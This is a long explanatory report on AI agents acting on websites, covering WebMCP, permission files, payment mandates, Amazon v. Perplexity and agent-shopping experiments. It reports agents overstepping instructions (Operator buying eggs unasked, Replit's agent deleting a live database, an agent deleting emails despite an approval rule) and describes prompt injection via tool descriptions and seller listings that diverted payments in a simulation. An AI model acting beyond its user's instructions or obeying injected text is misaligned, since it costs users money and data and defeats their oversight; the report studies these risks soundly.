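An agent that books through the clinic's WebMCP tool reads a description of the tool and a short result instead of a page full of reviews, notices and advertisements. That leaves an attacker fewer places to put hostile text.

The description and the result are still untrusted text. Chrome for Developers identifies two ways to attack an agent through WebMCP. A dishonest site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. An honest site can also pass on hostile text in a tool's output, such as in user comments. The WebMCP group also discussed attacks through a tool's inputs, according to W3C minutes from December 2025. An agent under an attacker's influence could send harmful values to an honest clinic's tool.

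Paola Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that the security and privacy section of the February 2026 draft specification contained only a placeholder and a link to another document. The draft now includes security and privacy considerations, but an agent still can't rely on `readOnlyHint` any more than on a tool's description, since the site supplies both. A site can also change its tools while an agent is working, so the agent may call a different tool from the one it examined.

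The draft also includes `requestUserInteraction()`, a function that lets a tool pause and ask the user for input. Chrome for Developers reported in September that developers were still discussing how to manage consent when several parties are involved. A dishonest site has no reason to ask, so the agent's maker would still need its own confirmation step.

Typed data could protect against prompt injection more than WebMCP's current design allows. WebMCP's input schema limits what the agent can send, but prompt injection depends more on what the agent receives. If software checks that a result contains only a date, a number or one of a few permitted words, an attacker has nowhere to write an instruction. A price published in this form, such as `totalCharge 72.00 EUR`, could still be false. Therapists' biographies and patients' reviews have to remain free text, so an agent would need some other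 protection when it reads them.

Shared definitions would also make a design such as CaMeL more practical on the Web. Its planner needs a description of each tool before it writes the program, and a description supplied by the clinic is untrusted text. The planner could instead use a standard definition of "book an appointment" that the agent's maker had already checked. Shared vocabularies would serve this purpose even as models get better at understanding language, although nobody has yet tested them with such a design on ordinary websites.

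The clinic can reduce the risk without waiting for a standard by leaving patients' reviews out of what its booking tool returns. The tool needs to return a confirmation number and a time.

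## Who decides what an agent may do on a website?

An agent can do something that nobody agreed to even if it hasn't been attacked. To book a medical appointment, for example, it needs three independent permissions: the patient must have delegated the booking, the clinic must accept bookings from software, and the law must allow the transaction.

| What the agent does | The patient | The website | The law |
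|---|---|---|---|
| Books at a clinic whose terms ban booking by software | Asked for it | Forbids it | Perhaps a breach of contract, but probably not hacking |
| Books through the clinic's tool when the patient wanted only a comparison | Did not ask for it | Allows it | The patient may still owe the cancellation fee |
| Reads a relative's insurance records with a password the relative once shared | Asked for it | Cannot tell who is using the password | May require the relative's own consent |

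### What the user delegates

A user who tells an agent to "sort out a physiotherapist for my knee" may want it to find one, book one, or book and pay. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

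Agents don't always follow clear instructions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to wait for approval before acting on an inbox, but it began deleting emails. Yue concluded that the agent had lost the instruction when its software condensed a long history to save space. A browser agent that keeps only brief notes on its earlier steps could lose a patient's instruction to "ask me first" in the same way. These cases became known because the users publicised them, so they don't show how often agents exceed their instructions.

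A confirmation step outside the model would have stopped all three if the user had read it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people approved them without checking. In an older experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students join a fictitious social network, and 98 per cent missed a clause in its terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. Few people read pages of terms, though, and users are more likely to read a box with one day, one price and one cancellation fee.

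A spending limit works even if nobody reads it. The patient could give the agent a virtual card number that the bank declines above 80 euros or after Friday. The bank enforces the limit, so a mistake by the model can't raise it. But the agent could still spend 72 euros at the wrong clinic or run up two 40-euro cancellation fees.

### A payment from request to receipt

A payment mandate is a statement, signed with a cryptographic key, of what the user agreed to buy and how much it may cost. The signature lets others check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal.

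Suppose North Street clinic asks new patients to pay its 72-euro charge in advance. In the version of AP2 that Google first published, the payment would work roughly like this:

1. The patient asks for an evening assessment costing no more than 80 euros. The agent's software records the request as an intent mandate.
2. The clinic's system offers Thursday at 17:40 for 72 euros and signs the offer. The signature commits the clinic to those terms for a short time.
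3. The patient's phone shows the offer on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The patient approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone adds the patient's signature. The offer is now a cart mandate.
4. The patient's wallet provider supplies a token that stands in for the card number. A payment mandate informs the bank and the card network that an agent took part, and whether the patient was present.
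5. The bank approves the payment, declines it, or asks for another check, such as a one-time code.
6. The clinic's payment processor takes the money and the clinic sends a receipt. The signed mandates remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

If the patient wants the agent to book a cancelled appointment overnight, when nobody is there to approve the offer, the patient signs the intent mandate beforehand, with limits on price and time. The agent can then buy anything within those limits. This is more convenient but leaves more to interpretation. The signature proves that the patient asked for "a physiotherapist nearby", but not that a clinic 35 minutes away counts as nearby. Even when the patient is present, a mandate can't prove that the patient read the screen or that the agent looked for a better offer.

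### Why robots.txt does not fit

Since 1994, websites have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list which pages crawlers may fetch. Nothing forces crawlers to obey it. The major search engines do, but companies that scrape as much data as possible often ignore it.

A search engine's crawler visits a website for the search engine and may fetch the whole site, whereas an agent booking a clinic appointment visits for one patient, who could open the same page by hand. The clinic might have closed its booking page to crawlers to keep old appointment times out of search results. If the agent obeyed that rule, it couldn't book for a patient the clinic wants, but if it ignored the rule, the clinic would have trouble distinguishing it from a scraper.

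The file also covers only fetching pages, while an agent can type text, select options and submit forms. A travel site, for example, has no standard way to let agents check seats but require a person's approval before they pay (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*). Many sites therefore use CAPTCHAs or block everything that looks automated.

### Proving who runs an agent

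Browsers identify themselves to websites in a line of text called the user-agent string, but any program can send any name. Web Bot Auth (described in the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*) would replace this with a cryptographic signature. The company that runs an agent creates two matching keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other at a fixed web address. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key. The clinic's server, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A header called `Signature-Agent` helps the server find the right key, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the current draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols.

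A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the company's private key. It doesn't prove that a patient asked for the booking, that the agent will behave well, or that the company is honest. Fraudsters can publish keys too, so the clinic still has to decide which companies to trust.

Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on its user's computer. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, somebody would extract it and sign requests in the browser maker's name, so the maker would have to give each copy a separate key or sign requests on its own servers.

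Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The working group's target date for submitting its main specifications for approval was 30 April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, but the group was still revising its draft in September. That draft replaced one by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in August. Cloudflare already checks Web Bot Auth signatures for websites that use its security services. It recommends that each signature expire after about a minute but doesn't check nonces, the single-use numbers that would stop someone from copying and resending a signed request before the signature expires.

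### A file of permitted actions

A signature identifies the agent's operator, but the agent still has to know what the clinic allows. Marro and colleagues propose that sites publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`. North Street's might include these rules:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content",
    "selector": "*",
    "allowed": true },
  { "verb": "click_element",
    "selector": "#confirm",
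    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Book more than one assessment for the same patient." }
]
```

A rule can let the agent read everything but require a person to approve the click on "Confirm". It can also set a rate, such as ten clicks an hour. The agent's harness can enforce these rules without the model by checking each click against the rules file before passing it to the browser.

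The guideline about duplicate bookings doesn't correspond to any single button, so the harness gives the text to the model and relies on the model to comply. An attacker could use such text for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues recommend treating the whole file as untrusted. The file can also direct agents to an API or an MCP server, which Marro and colleagues consider almost always better than clicking.

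The clinic can't verify any of this. It receives a click on "Confirm" but no evidence that a person approved it, and a dishonest agent can ignore the file. Marro and colleagues accept this limit, but they expect many agent makers to comply if that keeps their agents from being blocked. Sites could then concentrate on stopping the rest. This is plausible for a clinic, which earns money from appointments whether a person or an agent books them. Marro and colleagues concede that the file suits advertising-funded sites less well, because even a well-behaved agent can reduce those sites' revenue.

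The proposal comes from researchers in the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group, not from the IETF or the W3C. They have built a Python library that reads the file and a tool that generates one from plain-language instructions. These prototypes show that agents could follow such rules, but the file will have little effect unless the makers of popular agents support it.

### Why sites turn agents away

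Websites may also refuse agents for reasons unrelated to advertising. A small clinic's server can easily handle one patient who checks for a cancelled appointment twice a day, but a thousand agents checking every minute might overload it. Agents could also book appointments their users never use. Fraudsters can use the same software to test stolen card numbers or open false accounts, and the clinic may be unable to tell their requests from a patient's.

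Large shops have more to lose from agents. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Advertisers pay to reach people, so Amazon has to detect and remove agents' page views before it bills them. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's complaint about the engineering work this requires. PYMNTS reports that Amazon had blocked dozens of outside agents while developing its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. Amazon may also want to protect shoppers, but it has a strong commercial reason to keep competing assistants out.

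The opposing argument starts from Rescorla's view that an agent is just another browser feature. If so, a person who is allowed to buy a keyboard on a website may also have software do the clicking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in a joint court brief with Mozilla and others.

Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that has its own shopfront and takes orders for many businesses. It fits less well when the customer has chosen the shop, logged in, and asked software to complete the purchase. The comparison also leaves open whether the software should identify itself. If it did, a clinic could slow down a faulty agent without blocking patients, but a shop could use the same information to exclude every competitor.

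### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first major court case on the question concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity then declined to identify Comet's AI assistant in the browser's user-agent string. Doing so would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

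Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers did more than assist, because they directed the assistant's actions inside password-protected parts of the store.

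Perplexity replied that its computers had never contacted Amazon's. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's machines sent Amazon no direct requests. The assistant also couldn't log in by itself, and the customer had to authorise any purchase manually.

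Judge Maxine Chesney called the dispute a close question but sided with Amazon in March 2026, ordering Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August.

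Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning. The court found that Perplexity doesn't access Amazon's servers directly, because only the browser exchanges data with them. Perplexity doesn't access them through the assistant either, because the customer gains access with the assistant's help. The assistant can't itself be the intruder, because the law applies to persons and the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", the court wrote.

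The court also considered that, if Amazon were right, customers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one. Courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. On the public interest, the court wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

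This victory is narrow. The court made no rule for agents in general and left other claims open, including torts (civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's contract). Its reasoning also depends heavily on where the browser runs. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's servers, so the same purchase through Operator would have connected the agent maker's computers directly to the shop's. The customer would hardly notice the difference, and the shop would receive the same clicks. Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid such direct connections.

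The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether customers could now face claims in Perplexity's place. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a supplier of software to ticket brokers, and wonders whether Amazon could similarly beat Perplexity on other legal grounds.

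On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that information from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling was limited to the facts before the court. One difficulty for the contract argument is that Amazon has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity, so it may have to argue that Perplexity wrongly led those customers to break them.

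On 20 September, the day before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon's store from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, complaining that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. A shop that can recognise an agent can therefore block it without winning a lawsuit.

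### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose the agent books Tuesday instead of Thursday, the patient doesn't notice, and the clinic charges 40 euros for the missed appointment. The contract is between the patient and the clinic. In the United States, almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews the transaction. The Act's official commentary treats such software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, also treats a program as an instrument, not a legal agent.

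The argument that helped Perplexity therefore works against the patient here, because if the agent is only the patient's tool, then the patient made the booking.

However, a court can undo a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other knew or should have known. A clinic that received eleven bookings for the same patient's knee, for example, probably could not collect eleven cancellation fees. The electronic transactions act also lets people cancel after an error if a site's software gave them no chance to correct it and they report it promptly. That rule covers an individual's own errors, such as typing the wrong quantity, but it is unclear whether it also covers errors by the individual's agent.

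Consumers in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. This would help someone whose agent bought the wrong keyboard, but not the patient, because the rule excludes healthcare.

Payment law mainly protects people against charges made by strangers. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but a patient who gave the agent a card would struggle to argue that the agent's charge was unauthorised. A customer who gives another person a debit card is generally liable for that person's transfers, even ones that exceed the customer's instructions, until the customer notifies the bank. How this rule applies to software is unsettled. In the EU, the bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and it bears the burden of proof if a payment is disputed.

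Signed mandates could make such disputes easier to resolve. If the patient approved an offer for Tuesday, the patient probably has to pay for the mistake. If the clinic signed an offer for Thursday but entered Tuesday in its calendar, the clinic is at fault. If the patient signed an intent mandate for Thursdays only and the agent bought a Tuesday appointment, the record suggests that the agent's maker is at fault.

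Getting money from the agent's maker is often difficult because software companies usually limit their liability in their terms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a cancellation fee alone.

It is harder for a business to blame its own agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If North Street's agent promised free cancellation, the clinic would struggle to charge the 40 euros. But if the patient's agent misread the fee, the clinic would probably keep the money, since few people would sue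 a software company over 40 euros.

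## What happens to publishers and shops when agents do the visiting?

The clinic earns 72 euros from an assessment whether a person or an agent books it. But the patient probably started with a search about knee pain and a free article on when to see a physiotherapist. The article's publisher earns money only if someone sees its advertisements, subscribes, or follows a link to a shop that pays it a commission.

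For almost thirty years, publishers let search engines copy their pages for free in an informal exchange for visitors. In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, Conroy argues that AI answers have broken this exchange because a site can now supply an answer without receiving a visit.

### What a missing visit costs

Suppose the knee-pain site earns 15 euros per 1,000 page views and the average visitor opens two pages. Each visit then earns 3 cents, and 200,000 visits a month earn 6,000 euros. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, also written for Cloudflare, reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40 per cent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. With a fall of that size, the site would lose 2,400 euros a month and still have to pay its writers.

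The publisher's loss depends on how many visits the software replaces, and very little on how many pages it reads. An agent that opens the article for one patient replaces one visit, so a payment of 3 cents would cover the loss. A search company that copies the article once to answer 1,000 people may replace 1,000 visits, worth 30 euros. A fair price would therefore depend on how the company uses the page, which the publisher usually can't see.

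A shop still makes the sale when an agent places the order, so its main loss is advertising income.

### Pages taken and visitors sent

The clearest evidence of lost visits concerns AI summaries in search results, not agents that act. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study that found people clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of Google searches that showed a summary, about half the rate for searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1 per cent of the time. Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

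Another common measure is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back. According to PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio*, Cloudflare calculates it by dividing the company's requests for HTML pages by the visits that arrive with a Referer header, a line in the browser's request that identifies the site the visitor came from. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) collected the monthly figures. SEOmator sells search-optimisation tools and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so both benefit when publishers worry about these numbers.

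| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No visitors counted |

SEOmator says Anthropic improved because Claude showed more links that people click. Perplexity also links to its sources, but its crawling grew much faster than the number of visitors it sent.

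OpenAI's October figure is misleading because ChatGPT's links stopped sending the Referer header. On SEOmator's own site, visits from ChatGPT rose 48 per cent between September and October, while the share that carried the header fell from about half to almost none. Visits from other companies' mobile and desktop apps often lack the header too, so all these ratios probably make the exchange look worse than it is.

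The ratio also combines different activities. In October, 43.8 per cent of AI bots' requests came from crawlers that collect training text, and 3.9 per cent were for pages that an assistant opened at a user's request. Agents that work inside the patient's own browser are mostly missing from these figures because their requests look like a person's. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) contrasts them with earlier AI fetchers, whose requests identified them by name. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about agents that book and buy.

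Google still sent about 91 per cent of the referral visits that Cloudflare counted in October, so most publishers can't realistically block it. Weiss and colleagues complain that Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, which makes it hard for a publisher to accept one and refuse the other. Blocking other AI companies can also reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. An earlier version put the loss at 23 per cent of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

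### Charging for pages

Some publishers now license their content to AI companies. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements since 2023, but they think licensing is unlikely to replace all the advertising and commission income that publishers have lost. Negotiating each contract separately also suits a national newspaper better than a small specialist site.

Cloudflare tried to automate the process in 2025 with Pay Per Crawl. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes how Cloudflare checks for payment before it passes an agent's request to the publisher. But a crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it, so Cloudflare is changing the scheme to Pay Per Use. In one pilot, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their work appears in its results. In another, agents that use You.com can buy a single piece of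 premium content. Conroy calls the scheme an experiment and gives no figure for what publishers have earned.

Publishers can charge for access only if they can also refuse it. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that Cloudflare set 15 September as the date to start blocking AI-training crawlers from pages with advertisements, unless a site's owner allows them. According to PPC Land, the rule applies to sites new to Cloudflare and covers agents as well as training crawlers. Requests in robots.txt have proved much weaker. According to TollBit data reported by Digiday, 30 per cent of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 ignored an explicit robots.txt rule. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies, so it too has an interest in the result.

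### Payments inside a web request

HTTP has had a status code for charging since 1997, "402 Payment Required", but for decades it had no practical way to pay. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase supplied one in May 2025 with a protocol called x402. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes the steps:

1. An agent requests a page or a service.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address for the payment and a list of the digital currencies it accepts.
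3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a currency tied to the dollar, and a blockchain records it.
4. The server sends what the agent asked for.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and nobody has to approve each payment. Very small charges become practical because each transfer costs less than a cent, whereas a card fee could exceed the price.

Agents had made more than 138 million payments on Coinbase's Base blockchain by October, according to the analysis company Chainalysis (cited in Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The amounts are small. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* found about $52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025, which is what Amazon earned from advertising about every seven hours in 2025.

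Some of this money isn't real commerce either. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* examines a 30-day period with a reported volume of $24 million. Only $3 million appeared on the blockchain, and $1.6 million was left after an analyst removed payments that people seemed to have made to themselves. This low estimate is more credible because a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency companies. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of almost 14 cents, so a few large payments may account for most of the money.

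Publishers probably receive very little of what agents spend. FintecDaily reports that agents spend the most on running language models, followed by data and search services. The knee-pain site could charge 3 cents through x402, but the patient's agent would probably find a similar article for free.

### Competing for an agent's choice

Yang and colleagues call the competition to be chosen by agents the "agent attention economy". For example, a clinic might pay for a better place in a directory that agents search, or bid in an auction to appear when an agent is looking for a physiotherapist. The directory's owner would earn money from these advertisements. Yang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and report no revenue from it.

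Such advertising makes sense only if sellers can influence an agent's choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent saw a screenshot and had to choose a good product for a typical person.

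The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, so a product's position was unrelated to its quality. They also varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random.

They then fitted the agents' choices to a standard statistical model that gives each product *j* a score *U*ⱼ. The probability that the agent chooses it is:

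P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, placing a product in the top row added 1.224 to its score, which multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 3.4. The table shows how several changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The figures for position and price are calculated from the paper's coefficients.

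| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price 10 per cent lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

For all three models, moving to the top row helped a seller more than a 10 per cent price cut. In a real shop, a high position can be a reasonable sign of popularity or relevance, but shops also sell high positions to advertisers, so an agent that favours them can cost its user money. The "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but a seller who paid for it could still gain overall if the payment also bought a place in the top row.

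The models still favoured particular positions when the researchers replaced the screenshot with structured data, in this case a plain JSON list. Telling them to ignore position hardly helped. A harness could shuffle the list before the model reads it, which would at least stop sellers from buying the advantage.

Sellers could also gain by rewriting their descriptions. The researchers gave a second model one product's details and the market shares of all eight products, and asked it to improve the description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

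An update to the agent can also shift sales from one seller to another, even if no seller changes anything. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller that had adapted its listings to the preview would have had to adapt them again.

The experiment probably exaggerates these effects for shoppers who know what they want. The three models made almost no mistakes when the request specified a brand, a colour or a budget. The shop also had no detailed product pages, and the researchers didn't compare the agents with people. All the models date from 2025, and the Gemini update suggests that newer ones may have different preferences.

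### When the seller has an agent too

If the clinic had its own agent, the patient's agent could ask it about details that the website leaves out. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of trade at Microsoft in *Magentic Marketplace*. Their larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other.

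Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, question their agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs 20 dollars on average, its value is 40 dollars, and a customer who gets the right meal for 18 dollars gains 22. A customer who pays 15 dollars at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted loses 15.

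When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum total benefit. With a more realistic search, the leading models still did better than an imaginary shopper who knew every menu and price but not which restaurants had the other features. Conversation between agents can therefore give customers useful information.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found, while Gemini contacted all of them but got no better results.

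One reason may be that agents tend to take the first offer. They accepted the first of three offers 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more by replying quickly than by improving their prices or quality. But that depends on whether the offers the agents turned down were better. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers were equally good too, taking the first did the customer no harm. The results for longer lists are better evidence of harm, because the agents made worse purchases.

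The researchers also let some businesses cheat by putting fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating business. The smaller models were also influenced by fake awards and reviews, which contain no hidden instructions for a security filter to find.

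The data was artificial, and none of the agents learned from experience. In a real market, customers could complain and businesses could build reputations. The simulation shows some ways such markets can fail, but not how often they will.

In *AgentWebBench*, Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026) tested a similar arrangement for finding information. They gave each of 100 websites its own agent, which controlled access to that site's documents. A user's agent had to choose which sites to query, instead of searching all 18.4 million documents at once. They ran the test with seven models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash.

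In ordinary web search, Gemini 3 Flash found the right document among its first three results 52 per cent of the time by asking site agents, and 60 per cent of the time with a central index. Asking site agents did better on short factual questions, at 68 per cent against 60, though the test had only 53 questions. The results for research reports are more worrying for publishers. With a central index, the agents cited a wide range of sources, including small forums. When they had to choose which site agents to ask, they mostly cited a few well-known sites, such as Wikipedia and ScienceDirect. Small sites may therefore be missed because the agents don't know about them.

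### Who gains?

Shoppers can gain a lot from an agent that checks every requirement and compares every offer. But the agents in these experiments overvalued the top row and accepted offers too soon, even though they were not set up to favour any seller. Better models may correct these mistakes, and some can be fixed in the software around the model.

Sellers that write for agents gain mainly at the expense of other sellers. Allouah and colleagues let only one of the eight sellers rewrite its description. If all eight had done so, their average gain in market share would have been zero, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent. Shoppers would benefit only if the new descriptions included facts that the old ones lacked.

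The companies that own the agents are in the strongest position. They choose which offers the model reads and in what order, and they could sell that order to advertisers. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an offer to the top row was worth as much to its seller as being able to charge about twice the price. An agent's owner could sell the top place without showing the model a "Sponsored" label, and the shopper would have trouble noticing. None of these experiments tested an agent whose owner did this. Competition might discourage it, since people can change agents and large shops can block them, but shoppers rarely find out about a better offer their agent passed over.

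A publisher that relies on advertising has good reason to withhold machine-readable data, because an agent that can get the facts directly doesn't have to send anyone to the page. Zhong and colleagues observe that sites are already restricting direct access to their content. The knee-pain site would need licence fees, payments per use or paying subscribers before it made sense to publish more of this data.

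The clinic has the opposite incentive, since it wants agents to find its price and free times. Whether it publishes them honestly depends on how agents choose between clinics. If agents accept every "Overall Pick" label and claimed award, an honest clinic loses patients to one that exaggerates. The companies that run agents could compare a clinic's published price with what it later charges their users, and rank clinics with false prices lower. Such checks would work for prices, opening hours and cancellation fees, but not for a claim that the clinic has the best physiotherapists in town.

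## How far has the Web changed, and what could come next?

How much the clinic should spend on agents depends on how many patients are likely to send one. Nobody publishes this figure for physiotherapy, but data from the second half of 2026 is enough to apply the four tests for a new phase of the Web: who reads, who acts, what sites publish, and who pays. The figures often conflict, usually because companies count different things.

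### Who reads?

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic for the first time in the Internet's history (Dallas Express, *Bots Surpass Human Traffic Online, Cloudflare CEO Says*, 2026). Cloudflare's data showed that bots made 57.5 per cent of webpage requests (Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026), but only 34.8 per cent of all requests that month (TechnologyChecker, *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?*, 2026).

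Both figures can be right. When a patient opens the clinic's booking page, the browser requests the page and then perhaps dozens of images, styles and scripts. A crawler often requests only the page, so bots make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Page requests | 2025 | 56.5% |
| Cloudflare | Page requests | June 2026 | 57.5% |
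| Cloudflare | All requests | July–September 2025 | 30.1% |
| Cloudflare | All requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests | October 2026 | 39.3% |
| Fastly | Web traffic on its network | July–September 2025 | 29% |
| Thales | Traffic on sites and applications it defends | 2026 report | 53% |

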